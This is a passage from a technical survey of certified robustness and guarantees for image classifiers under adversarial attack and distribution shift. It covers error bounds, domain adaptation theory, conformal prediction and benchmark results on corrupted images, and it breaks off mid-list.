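Excluding a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, samples from different classes are always more than twice the usual attack size apart. If the same were true of the classes as a whole, a classifier that knew every possible image of each class and chose the class of the nearest one would be right under attacks of the usual size.

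A sample can overstate that separation but not understate it, because further pictures may fall between those already collected. This matters for a disagreement about CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues found networks much easier to fool on CIFAR-10 than on digits enlarged to a similar number of pixels, and suspected that the photographs themselves limit robustness more. But Bhagoji and colleagues found that ℓ2 attacks must be much larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST before the minimum error reaches 50 per cent. Their result is strong evidence that the sampled images can be separated, but 2,000 images cover much less of the variety of photographs than of handwritten digits.

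The ℓ∞ distances are also of little use for judging robustness to occlusion. Two images can be 0.8 apart because of a single pixel, and covering that pixel removes the difference.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Yang and colleagues describe a problem, constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, in which robustness conflicts with accuracy. One feature indicates the correct class, say, 95 per cent of the time. Many other features are each only weakly related to the class, with an average value of $r$ for one class and $-r$ for the other, and a lot of noise. Adding up the weak features can give almost perfect accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each of them by $2r$ can make them indicate the wrong class. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists this attack but loses the extra accuracy.

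Bhagoji and colleagues analyse a similar conflict exactly for two Gaussian classes. Let the class averages be $(1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and its negative, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 on each feature. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.5 can remove the difference between the class averages in the last four features.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under ℓ∞ attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
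| Best without an attack (uses all five features) | 7.9% | 36.2% |
| Best under the attack (uses the first feature) | 15.9% | 30.9% |

With an ℓ2 attack the conflict disappears, and the classifier that uses all five features is best at every attack size. The conflict in this example comes from the mismatch between the attack's norm and the shape of the noise, so it is not a general consequence of requiring robustness.

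Yang and colleagues reject the general law for a different reason. In the setting Tsipras and colleagues study, the classes overlap and the theorem requires attacks of size at least $2r$, whereas the image classes in the table are separated by much more than the usual attack size. If that separation holds for the whole population, one classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust at these attack sizes. Accuracy and robustness can still conflict where classes overlap or attacks are larger, as with the covered 3 and 8.

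### What exists and what can be learned

In 2020, Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified 93.8 per cent of unaltered test images but none under a PGD attack of size 0.031. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered test images to 83.5 per cent and raised it on attacked ones to 43.5 per cent. The adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93 per cent of the attacked *training* images, so it had learned a rule that was robust on images it had seen but worked much less well on new ones.

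Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training and usually reduces overfitting. It raised accuracy under attack from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent for a method that also penalises changes in the network's output, but slightly lowered it for ordinary adversarial training. The current record-holder on CIFAR-10 learned from 300 million generated images, which fits the view that a shortage of data was part of the problem.

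*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a "No Free Robustness" theorem for a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can always learn a perfectly accurate one. The paper argues that learning a robust classifier needs more data.

Training data can be enough to learn an accurate classifier but not a robust one. Suppose a picture has 20 black-or-white pixels and one faint pixel whose sign always gives the class. The 20 pixels also determine the class, but only through an arbitrary table with $2^{20}$ entries, about a million. A learner soon discovers the faint pixel and makes no errors. But an attacker can reverse that pixel, so a robust classifier needs the table. A training set of 60,000 pictures reveals at most 6 per cent of the table, and the learner can only guess the class for the remaining patterns.

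The number of examples needed can also grow with the number of pixels. In a low-noise Gaussian problem introduced by Schmidt and colleagues, learning to withstand ℓ∞ changes of size $\beta$ on $d$ features takes a number of examples nearly proportional to $\beta^2 d$. Bhagoji and colleagues derive the exact minimum error for any number of examples in a more general version, so in that setting a better algorithm cannot remove the need for these examples.

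Even unlimited data may not be enough to find a robust classifier in practice. Bubeck and colleagues constructed problems in which one exists, but no efficient algorithm that learns only from statistical averages of the data can find it.

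## What can be guaranteed under distribution shift

A classifier can learn its training population $P$ perfectly and still fail on the population $Q$ of pictures it receives later. A guarantee for $Q$ has to assume something about how $Q$ relates to $P$, and the right assumption depends on the kind of shift.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the mix of pictures changes, but each picture keeps the same class probabilities, as when a wildlife camera's classifier is trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. In label shift, the class frequencies change, but the pictures within each class look the same. For example, a street might have more bicycles and fewer cars in summer.

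The correct class for a given picture can also change. If a city reclassifies electric bicycles as motorbikes, photographs of them need a new label. No method can detect this change from unlabelled pictures alone, because the pictures stay the same.

### Populations that overlap

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The classifier is wrong" is an event, so

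$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_P(f) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If a classifier has an error of 2 per cent on the original distribution, and the shifted distribution $Q$ is at a total variation distance of 0.1 from it, the error on $Q$ is at most 12 per cent. This holds for any classifier, including a deep network, and for any kind of shift at that distance. It is the best possible bound from these two numbers, because the error is exactly 12 per cent when $Q$ moves 0.1 of the total probability from pictures the classifier gets right to pictures it gets wrong.

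The bound guarantees nothing if every new picture is occluded and no training picture was. The event "something covers the object" then has probability 0 under $P$ and 1 under $Q$, so the distance is 1. Even if one training picture in a hundred was occluded, the distance is at least 0.99. The classifier might still do well on the new pictures, but total variation does not measure how much a covered bicycle resembles an uncovered one.

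Weber and colleagues use the Hellinger distance $H$, where $1 - H^2$ is the integral of $\sqrt{p\,q}$ over the two densities. It also runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with no overlap. Their bound on the error is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(f) \;\le\; \sin^2(\alpha + \beta), \qquad \sin^2\alpha = \mathrm{err}_P(f), \quad \cos\beta = 1 - H^2,$$

as long as the two angles add up to at most 90 degrees. With an error of 2 per cent and $H$ = 0.1, both angles are about 8.1 degrees and the new error is at most 7.8 per cent. Populations at this Hellinger distance can have a total variation distance of up to 0.14, from which the simpler bound would give only 16 per cent.

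One of their experiments uses handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red. A classifier trained to separate the two groups learns the colours and fails when they are swapped. Suppose the classifier makes no errors on $P$, and $Q$ consists of 90 per cent original digits and 10 per cent digits with swapped colours, which it always gets wrong. The formula then gives 10 per cent, which is exactly the error on $Q$.

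For label shift the bound can be very loose. If two classes go from equal shares to 80 and 20 per cent, the Hellinger distance $H$ is 0.23, and for a classifier with 2 per cent error the bound guarantees only that the new error is at most 20 per cent. The new error can actually be at most 3.2 per cent, because label shift doesn't change the error rate within each class. That maximum occurs when all the mistakes are in the class that became more common, which then has an error rate of 4 per cent. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this looseness, which arises because the bound covers every shift with the same Hellinger distance.

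The method needs only the classifier's losses on a sample from $P$, and its certificates hold with 99 per cent confidence. It gave the first non-trivial certificates of this kind for a full-size ImageNet network. But the user has to supply the Hellinger distance between $P$ and the shifted distribution, and Weber and colleagues say that estimating it from images is still largely an open problem. It can't be computed by treating a finite sample as the population, because a sample has Hellinger distance 1 from any continuous distribution.

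### Counting only the differences that classifiers can detect

Total variation considers every event, including ones that have no bearing on the classifiers in use. Ben-David and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), therefore fix a class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers and prove, for every $h$ in it,

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_P(h) + D + \lambda .$$

$D$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal H$, between how often the two disagree on $P$ and how often they disagree on $Q$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\mathrm{err}_P(h^*) + \mathrm{err}_Q(h^*)$ that a single classifier $h^*$ in $\mathcal H$ can achieve.

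To prove the bound, first note that $h$ can be wrong on $Q$ only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Second, their rate of disagreement is at most $D$ higher on $Q$ than on $P$. Third, they disagree on $P$ only where at least one of them is wrong. If $h$ has an error of 2 per cent on $P$, $D = 0.03$ and $\lambda = 0.04$, its error on $Q$ is at most 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 per cent.

Labelled pictures from $P$ give the first term, and unlabelled pictures from both populations are enough to estimate $D$. However, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that all known algorithms for computing such distances take exponential time, even for classifiers that threshold a weighted sum. Measuring $\lambda$ requires new labels because it includes an error on $Q$.

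For deep networks, $D$ improves little on total variation. If a network can distinguish covered pictures from uncovered ones, a slightly larger network can match another network's answers on all uncovered pictures, which come from $P$, and differ from them on all covered pictures, which come from $Q$. $D$ is then 1.

In *Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation*, also from 2010, Ben-David and colleagues study learners that have labelled pictures from $P$ but only unlabelled ones from $Q$. They prove that even under covariate shift, neither a small $\lambda$ nor a small $D$ is enough for such a learner to succeed without the other.

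The coloured digits illustrate why $D$ must be small. Suppose small digits are green and large digits are red in the training set, and the colours are swapped in all the new pictures. The true class may follow either the shape or the colour. The training labels and the new unlabelled pictures are the same in both cases, and in each case some classifier is perfect on both populations. But the right answers on the new pictures are opposite, so any learner's error rates on them in the two cases add up to 100 per cent, and at least one of the rates is 50 per cent or more.

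An example for the other result uses pictures with a single pixel. The training pictures have brightness 0, 0.02, 0.04, ..., 0.98, and all belong to class "yes". The new pictures have brightness 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99. If every classifier in $\mathcal H$ answers "yes" above some threshold, any two of them disagree on an interval, and every interval contains nearly equal shares of the two populations, so $D$ is only 0.02. But the new pictures could all be "yes" or all be "no", and the learner again cannot tell which. In the "no" case, $\lambda$ is 1.

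A common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to training images that resemble the new ones. The same paper shows that this reweighting can help greatly in one problem and do great harm in another, even when the learner cannot tell the two problems apart.

### From certified pictures to a certified population

Robustness certificates can use the resemblance between a covered picture and its original. Suppose each new picture is an altered version of one from $P$ with the same true class. The classifier is then right on the new picture if it was right on the original and had a certificate that covers the alteration. So

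$$\text{accuracy on } Q \;\ge\; \text{certified accuracy on } P \;-\; \text{share of alterations outside the threat model}.$$

If a shift moves pictures by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.05, at most 0.05/0.5, or 10 per cent, of them can move by 0.5 or more. The noised diffusion classifier had a certified accuracy of 70.7 per cent at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so its accuracy on the shifted population is at least 70.7 − 10 = 60.7 per cent. The same calculation at other radii gives other lower bounds for the same shift.

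| Radius | Certified accuracy | Largest share that can move this far | Guaranteed accuracy on $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 20% | 62.2% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 10% | 60.7% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 6.7% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 5% | 33.2% |

Combining the radii gives a stronger guarantee. Count the 17.8 per cent of pictures without a certificate at 0.25 as errors. To flip the 11.5 per cent that have a certificate at 0.25 but not at 0.5, the shift must use up 0.029 of the average movement. The other 0.021 can flip at most another 4.3 per cent, since each of those pictures has to move by 0.5. Accuracy therefore stays above 66 per cent. (Each certified accuracy has a standard error of about two points.)

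An average movement of 0.05 is very small: brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.01 moves it by 0.55. None of the radii in the table gives a guarantee if pictures move by 0.55 on average, but if no picture moves further than 0.55, all the certificates at 0.75 apply and accuracy is at least 54.5 per cent.

Total variation gives a tighter bound when changes are rare but large. Suppose one picture in a hundred gains a sticker that moves it by 8.7. The average movement is 0.087, so the bound based on it allows a loss of 17 points at radius 0.5. Total variation is at most 0.01, which limits the loss to one point.

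Patch certificates can guarantee accuracy even when a bound based on total variation distance guarantees nothing. If every new photograph is an ImageNet photograph with a square sticker covering up to 2 per cent of it, the total variation distance between the distributions of original and new photographs may be 1, but PatchCleanser's accuracy is still at least its certified 62.1 per cent. If 5 per cent of the new photographs have larger stickers, the guarantee falls to 57.1 per cent.

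### Training for the worst nearby population

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, train a network directly against shifted populations. Write $\ell(z)$ for the network's loss on a picture $z$. An attacker may replace a training picture $z_0$ by any $z$ but pays a price $\gamma$ for each unit of squared distance. The attacker's best net result is

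$$\phi_\gamma(z_0) = \max_z \left\{ \ell(z) - \gamma \|z - z_0\|_2^2 \right\}.$$

Rearranging gives $\ell(z) \le \phi_\gamma(z_0) + \gamma\|z - z_0\|_2^2$ for every pair of pictures. If the average squared movement is at most $\rho$, the average loss on the new population is at most $\gamma\rho$ plus the average of $\phi_\gamma$. With $\gamma$ = 2, $\rho$ = 0.05 and an average $\phi_\gamma$ of 0.4, the average loss is at most 0.5.

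This is a proof only if the attacker's maximization problem is solved exactly, which is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units. Sinha and colleagues therefore use smooth units, so that the gradient of the loss changes at a limited rate. If $\gamma$ is large enough, the penalty for changing the input outweighs the curvature of the loss, so the problem has a single maximum that gradient ascent can find. A smaller $\gamma$ would protect against larger shifts, but the method would then be a heuristic, like ordinary adversarial training.

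To cover the whole population, the certificate must also include a term that accounts for the finite training sample. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may make the bounds too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out when they plot the certificate. In their MNIST experiment, the curvature condition held for 98 per cent of the training images. The plotted curve is therefore good evidence about the worst-case loss, but not a complete proof.

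A bound on the loss is also weaker than a bound on the error. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, because its true class has probability at most one half. An average loss of 0.5 therefore allows an error rate of up to 72 per cent.

### Noise that matches the shift

Wasserstein guarantees usually require a smooth network or a known Lipschitz constant. Kumar and colleagues avoid both requirements by adding random noise to each input before an arbitrary network classifies it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and an average ℓ2 movement of $\varepsilon$, accuracy changes by at most

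$$\psi(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the error function. This is the total variation distance between two clouds of noise whose centres are $\varepsilon$ apart. Before the noise, a picture and its altered version may have nothing in common as far as total variation is concerned. After it, the two clouds overlap heavily, so the network's chance of being right is similar for both. Averaging over the population preserves the bound because $\psi$ rises ever more slowly.

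At $\sigma = 0.5$, an average movement of 0.05 lowers accuracy by at most 4 points, and one of 0.5 lowers it by at most 38. The guarantee limits only the average movement, so it also covers an attacker who changes difficult pictures less and vulnerable ones more. These bounds apply to a classifier that uses a single noisy copy of each picture. Such a classifier may be less accurate on $P$ than one that takes a vote over many copies, but certification is fast. Kumar and colleagues certified a whole population in about 25 seconds, using 100,000 samples.

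Noise can also be applied to the parameters of a colour shift instead of to individual pixels. Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue values by powers of two, rescale the picture so that its largest value is 1, and measure the shift by the three exponents. Increasing one exponent by 1 doubles that colour's values throughout the picture before rescaling, which can be a very large change in ℓ2 distance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the exponents, an average shift of 0.1 lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

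Some shifts do not weaken the guarantee, however large they are. If the noise rotates the hue by a uniformly random angle, any further rotation leaves the distribution of noisy pictures unchanged. A classifier that sees one randomly chosen colour channel had a certified accuracy of 87.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 under colour shifts of any size.

The distance between two pictures is infinite if no colour change turns one into the other, so the guarantee does not cover a shift that adds snow or a lamp post to every scene. Kumar and colleagues leave weather and facial expressions to future work because their distances come from fixed formulas that may not describe such changes.

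### A missing condition in a recent bound

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, try to connect network verification with covariate shift. They claim that

$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; R_P(f) + \rho L ,$$

where $R$ is the average loss, $\rho$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two populations of unlabelled pictures, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the picture while the true class stays fixed. A verifier can supply $L$ for a trained network.

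The bound is false under the stated assumptions. Suppose pictures with brightness below 0.5 are labelled "dark" and the others "light". In $P$, 99 per cent of pictures have brightness 0.49 and 1 per cent have 0.51. In $Q$ the shares are reversed. The change from $P$ to $Q$ is a covariate shift with a Wasserstein distance of just 0.0196. A classifier that always answers "dark" has $L$ = 0, so the bound implies that its error stays at 1 per cent, but its error on $Q$ is 99 per cent.

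The lemma that Gokavarapu and colleagues present as their new step contains a mistake. It compares the average loss at two nearby pictures but uses the first picture's class probabilities for both. Under covariate shift, each picture's class probabilities stay the same between training and test, but neighbouring pictures can still have different class probabilities.

The inequality becomes correct if each picture keeps its class when it moves. Kumar and colleagues impose this condition by making the distance between different classes infinite. A worked example in the 2026 paper also assumes this, by moving each label with its picture, but the theorem does not.

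Another example in the paper is meant to show that a small shift is dangerous when sensitivity is uncontrolled, but it uses a constant classifier, which has no sensitivity to the picture. The classifier's error rises from 0 to 100 per cent only because the example changes all the labels. The paper also promises an explicit term for finite samples but never gives one, and it reports no experiments. Once the condition is corrected, the result is a standard inequality that is useful only if $L$ is small. For deep networks, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants usually gives a large overestimate of $L$.

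### Shifts learned by a generative network

No simple formula describes how snow changes a picture, but a generative network can learn to add snow from examples. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), devotes a chapter to certified robustness against real-world shifts modeled this way. The generative network $G$ takes a picture $x$ and a short code $z$ and produces an altered picture $G(x, z)$. Different codes might give light or heavy snow. A verifier then treats $G$ and the classifier as one network and tries to prove that the label stays the same for every code within some radius.

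The code has far fewer entries than the picture, but a small change in it can alter every pixel. This makes it possible to certify changes far too large for an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ certificate. It also makes verification harder, because generative networks often use S-shaped units such as the sigmoid, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 but is curved everywhere, unlike a ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces.

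Robey's chapter handles S-shaped units by counterexample-guided refinement. The verifier first encloses each unit's curve between straight lines and searches for a code that changes the label. If it finds none, the proof is complete, since the enclosure includes everything the real network can do. If it finds one, it checks the code on the real network. If the label does not change there, the verifier tightens the lines where they were too loose and searches again. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the method applies to neural networks, but not yet at ImageNet scale.

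The proof covers the pictures $G$ can produce, and real snow may look different. The network with two pixels and two ReLU units shows what can go wrong. Its score at (0.6, 0.4) was 0.3, and the label was safe if a shadow dimmed both pixels by the same share, up to 37.5 per cent. Suppose $G$ learned this kind of shadow, but real dusk dims the second pixel proportionally one and a half times as much as the first. When the first pixel loses 30 per cent, the certificate for $G$ still holds, but the real picture is (0.42, 0.22) and its score is −0.06.

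The population rule applies here too, so the guaranteed accuracy is the certified accuracy minus the share of real alterations that $G$ cannot reproduce with any of the certified codes. Estimating that share requires real pictures taken under the new conditions, preferably of scenes whose unaltered appearance is known.

### Refusing to answer

A learner that may refuse to classify some inputs can have a guarantee even when little is known about $Q$. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2020) gives one such guarantee. The learner receives labelled pictures from $P$ and a batch of unlabelled test pictures, which an adversary may choose freely. It outputs a classifier and the set of pictures it will classify. If the true labels come from one fixed rule in the learner's class, then with high probability it makes few errors on the test pictures it classifies and refuses few ordinary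 pictures from $P$.

The algorithm fits a classifier to the training labels, then searches for another in the hypothesis class that fits them equally well but labels many test pictures differently. It declines to label the pictures on which the two differ, then repeats the search. For the coloured digits, a classifier that uses colour and one that uses shape both fit the training labels but give different labels to every swapped digit, so the algorithm labels none of the swapped digits. This avoids the impossibility result, but the user gets no answers for those digits.

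The theorem covers any class of limited complexity, including neural networks of a fixed size, but in practice it guarantees nothing about them. Up to logarithmic factors, the guaranteed error and refusal rates are about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. With $d$ equal to a million and 60,000 examples, this is about 4, which is uninformative because a rate cannot exceed 1. The algorithm also has to find the best-fitting classifier exactly, which nobody can do efficiently for networks in general.

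Klivans and colleagues let the learner reject the new population as a whole. In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner runs a test on unlabelled pictures from both populations. If the test passes, the classifier's error on $Q$ is provably low, whatever inputs $Q$ contains. The test must pass with high probability when the inputs of $P$ and $Q$ have the same distribution, but it may fail when the distributions differ, even if the difference is harmless.

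Suppose a classifier thresholds a weighted sum of two features, and the training data determine the direction of the boundary to within one degree. The right answer is then uncertain only for inputs in a thin wedge around the boundary, so the learner can check how many of the new inputs lie there. If 1 per cent do, the error on $Q$ is at most 1 per cent, wherever the other inputs are. The learner rejects if most of the new inputs lie in the wedge.

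A more general test compares the moments of the training and test data, meaning the averages of products of up to $k$ features. If the moments match, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments, and a good fit on $P$ carries over to $Q$. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with $k = 4$ the test would have to compare about 3.7 trillion averages.

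When no classifier in the class is perfect on both populations, the guaranteed error includes a multiple of $\lambda$, the term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound that cannot be measured. Klivans and colleagues prove that the error guarantee of every method of this kind must include such a term.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to neural networks that predict a number instead of a class. The table shows how the running time grows for some of the models, where $d$ is the number of features, $\varepsilon$ the permitted extra error, $s$ the size of a decision tree, $k$ the number of units in a network's first hidden layer and $t$ the network's depth.

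| Model | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, boundary through the origin | Log-concave (for example Gaussian) | Polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ |
| Weighted sum, any boundary, no label noise | Gaussian | $d^{\,O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| Decision tree | Random bits | $d^{\,O(\log (s/\varepsilon))}$ |
| Network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
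| Deeper network with Lipschitz units | Bounded | Polynomial in $d$, times about $2^{\,k\sqrt k\,2^{t-1}/\varepsilon}$ |

The guarantees therefore cover deep networks in theory. But with 100 units in the first layer, a depth of 3 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the exponent in the last row is about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The results for bounded inputs also need a condition that stops rare training inputs from dominating the averages of polynomials. $Q$ may contain any inputs, but its labels must not be too extreme, a condition that Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove is necessary. Their learner fits a polynomial regression that predicts nearly as well as the best network in the class. Because it fits this regression instead of training a network, it cannot certify a deep network that someone has already trained.

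### Answering with a set of classes

Conformal prediction works with any trained classifier, including a deep network. It outputs a set of classes, such as "bicycle or motorbike", and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90 per cent. The user takes 999 labelled pictures that the classifier has not trained on and scores how badly the classifier's output fits each picture's true class. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new picture, the set contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new picture comes from the same population as the 999, its true class's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the true class is in the set at least 90 per cent of the time.

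Under distribution shift this argument fails, but the total variation bound still applies, because it holds for any event, including the event that the prediction set misses the true class. At a total variation distance of 0.1, the sets contain the true class at least 80 per cent of the time.

For covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) restore the full guarantee by weighting each calibration picture by the ratio of its probability under $Q$ to its probability under $P$. Suppose 10 per cent of the calibration pictures show dusk, and the unweighted threshold misses the true class for 5 per cent of daytime pictures and 55 per cent of dusk pictures. It misses 10 per cent overall, as intended, but 30 per cent if half the new pictures show dusk. Giving each dusk picture a weight of 5 and each daytime picture a weight of 0.56 makes the calibration set match the new mix, and the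 weighted threshold misses 10 per cent again.

The weights must be known, and they are hard to estimate for photographs. If $P$ contains no dusk pictures, no weights can make up for their absence. The same is true when every new picture is occluded.

A set can also be correct but useless, as when it lists every class. The 90 per cent is an average over all pictures, so it isn't guaranteed for the pictures that receive a single class. If half the pictures get a single class and all the misses fall among them, one in five of those single-class answers is wrong.

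## How these classifiers fare on shifted and occluded data

Guarantees for shifted populations need either a known distance between the old and new populations of images or certificates that cover the change. For fog, or for tissue samples from a new hospital, nobody has a distance small enough or certificates large enough to give a useful guarantee. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on shifted images directly.

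### How researchers measure a shift

The easiest way to test a classifier on shifted data is to alter an existing test set with a program. Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, do this to ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The images keep their true labels and the severity can be adjusted, but simulated fog differs from real fog. Collecting new images avoids that problem but takes more work. The Camelyon17 benchmark, for example, tests classifiers on microscope images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Other benchmarks divide a single collection into groups and report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, such as blond men in a set of portraits where nearly all the blond people are women.

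A classifier can score well on shifted pictures simply because it is good at the task. When trained networks' accuracy on the shifted population is plotted against their accuracy on the original one, the points often lie near a line. Taori and colleagues (2020) call a network's height above that line its effective robustness. Suppose ordinary networks that score 80 per cent on the original test score 65 on the shifted one, and those that score 90 score 77. The line predicts a shifted score of 71 per cent for a network that scores 85 on the original test. If such a network reaches 75, its effective robustness is 4 points.

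### Smoothed classifiers in bad weather

*A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2022) reports smoothing certificates for corrupted pictures, with $\sigma$ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet. The table gives the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified picture as zero. "Noise" means ordinary training on noisy copies, and "best" means the variant of the paper's own training method that did best on each dataset's corruptions.

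| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, best | ImageNet, noise | ImageNet, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.751 |
| All 15 corruptions | 0.363 | 0.460 | 0.256 | 0.399 |
| Noise, pixelation, JPEG | 0.435 | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.564 |
| Blur, elastic distortion | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.228 | 0.389 |
| Weather, brightness, contrast | 0.301 | 0.384 | 0.155 | 0.242 |

Bad weather and changes in brightness or contrast reduce the noise-trained ImageNet classifier's average radius by 74 per cent. The average falls when the classifier gets fewer pictures right and when its radii shrink, so the drop could come from either or both. If 60 pictures in 100 are right, each with a radius of 1, and wrong answers count as 0, the average is 0.6. It falls to 0.3 if half the right answers are lost or if every radius halves.

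Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute the pattern to spatial frequency. Haze varies slowly across a picture, so it is low-frequency, while grain is high-frequency. Most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies, but the energy of Gaussian noise is spread evenly across all frequencies, so relative to the photograph, noise disturbs mainly the fine detail. A network trained on noisy copies is therefore exposed to little low-frequency corruption of the kind haze causes.

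One experiment on CIFAR-10 added a single wave pattern of ℓ2 length 4 to each picture. The average certified radius was below 0.3 for all three training methods when the wave had low or middle frequency, but stayed large when it had high frequency. These results do not contradict any certificate, because smoothing with $\sigma$ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above about 0.95, far less than the waves' length of 4.

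Sun and colleagues reject the explanation that foggy pictures are just hard, because networks with empirical defences kept high accuracy under attack on the same corruptions. That is decent evidence that the pictures remain recognisable, although those networks offer no certificates.

The proposed remedy, FourierMix, changes the strength and phase of every frequency in a training picture and mixes the result with geometrically transformed copies. Training also penalises predictions that differ between versions of the same picture. On ImageNet, most of the gain comes from the penalty. Adding a simpler consistency penalty to noise training raises the average radius on corrupted pictures from 0.256 to 0.395, and FourierMix adds only another 0.004. Even the best ImageNet classifier in the table loses about two thirds of its radius in the last row.

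The choice of corruptions also affects which method looks best. AutoAugment, which trains on varied image edits, scored higher than plain noise training on CIFAR-10-C (0.372 against 0.363) but lower on a second benchmark with ten other corruptions (0.304 against 0.314). Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute this mainly to the overlap between AutoAugment's edits and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. A method can therefore do well on a corruption benchmark because its training images were altered in ways similar to the test images.

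### Certified and wrong

A certificate computed on a foggy picture shows that the label is stable, not that it is right.

At (0.8, 0.6), the two-pixel linear classifier has a score of 2, its prediction is right, and the certified radius is 0.4. At dusk, both pixels fall to half their brightness, giving (0.4, 0.3). The score is now −0.4, so the label is wrong, with a certified radius of 0.08. At a quarter of the original brightness, the picture is (0.2, 0.15), the score is −1.6, and the radius for the wrong label grows to 0.32. All three certificates are correct, but a user who took a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy answer would trust the wrong label more at quarter brightness than at half brightness.

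The average certified radius avoids this mistake, but computing it requires the true labels of the corrupted pictures.

### Networks trained for bound propagation

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) took networks trained for ℓ∞ certificates and measured their accuracy, not their certificates, on CIFAR-10-C and a similar set of 15 corruptions of MNIST digits. Compared with ordinary training, certified training improved accuracy under blur, noise and pixelation. It did not help with brightness changes on MNIST, and it reduced accuracy under brightness and contrast changes on CIFAR-10. Smoothing, which gives a quite different kind of certificate, shows a similar pattern.

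Mao and colleagues suggest that certified training improves behaviour only near the original images, and that a change in brightness moves every pixel out of that neighbourhood. This is plausible, but training on MNIST with ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3 instead of 0.1 made little difference for most corruptions, which suggests that the size of the neighbourhood is not the only factor. Models with higher certified accuracy were also not reliably more accurate on corrupted digits.

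Their measure also needs careful interpretation because it divides accuracy on corrupted pictures by accuracy on clean ones. This hardly matters on MNIST, where every network scores above 98 per cent on clean digits. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the SABR method at 8/255 scores 52.7 per cent on clean pictures, against 91.3 for ordinary training. Even if the SABR network lost no accuracy to corruption, the ordinary network would match its accuracy on corrupted pictures while keeping only 58 per cent of its own clean accuracy.

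Some certificates target the corruption itself. *GSmooth* (2022) smooths over the parameters of image transformations such as zoom blur, and reports better accuracy on most of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions tested. Accuracy was higher on these corruptions than under adaptive attacks, as expected, because the benchmark's corruptions are chosen without regard to the classifier.

Smoothing can also cause a distribution shift, because the denoiser makes errors, and the damage is worst at large radii. On MNIST, the retraining method of Hedayatnia and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8 to 92.0 per cent. The test digits were not shifted, so this is not evidence that the method helps with shifted inputs such as foggy images.

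*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the part of a network it extracts for a concept stays the same when a few example pictures change. The extracted parts are also more accurate than uncertified ones on ImageNet-C and other shifted datasets, but the proof covers only the choice of examples, so it doesn't explain the higher accuracy.

### Classifiers that must explain the whole picture

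An ordinary network can lower its training loss by relying on a shortcut, such as recognising a waterbird by the water behind it. A generative classifier has to model the bird as well as the water. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether this helps under distribution shift. For images, they used diffusion classifiers, which choose the class name that gives the lowest denoising error. For text, they used a language model that predicts a comment word by word from its class, and chose the class that made the comment most probable.

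They used five benchmarks:

- Waterbirds pairs waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds that usually match.
- CelebA asks whether a person is blond.
- Camelyon17 moves to a new hospital.
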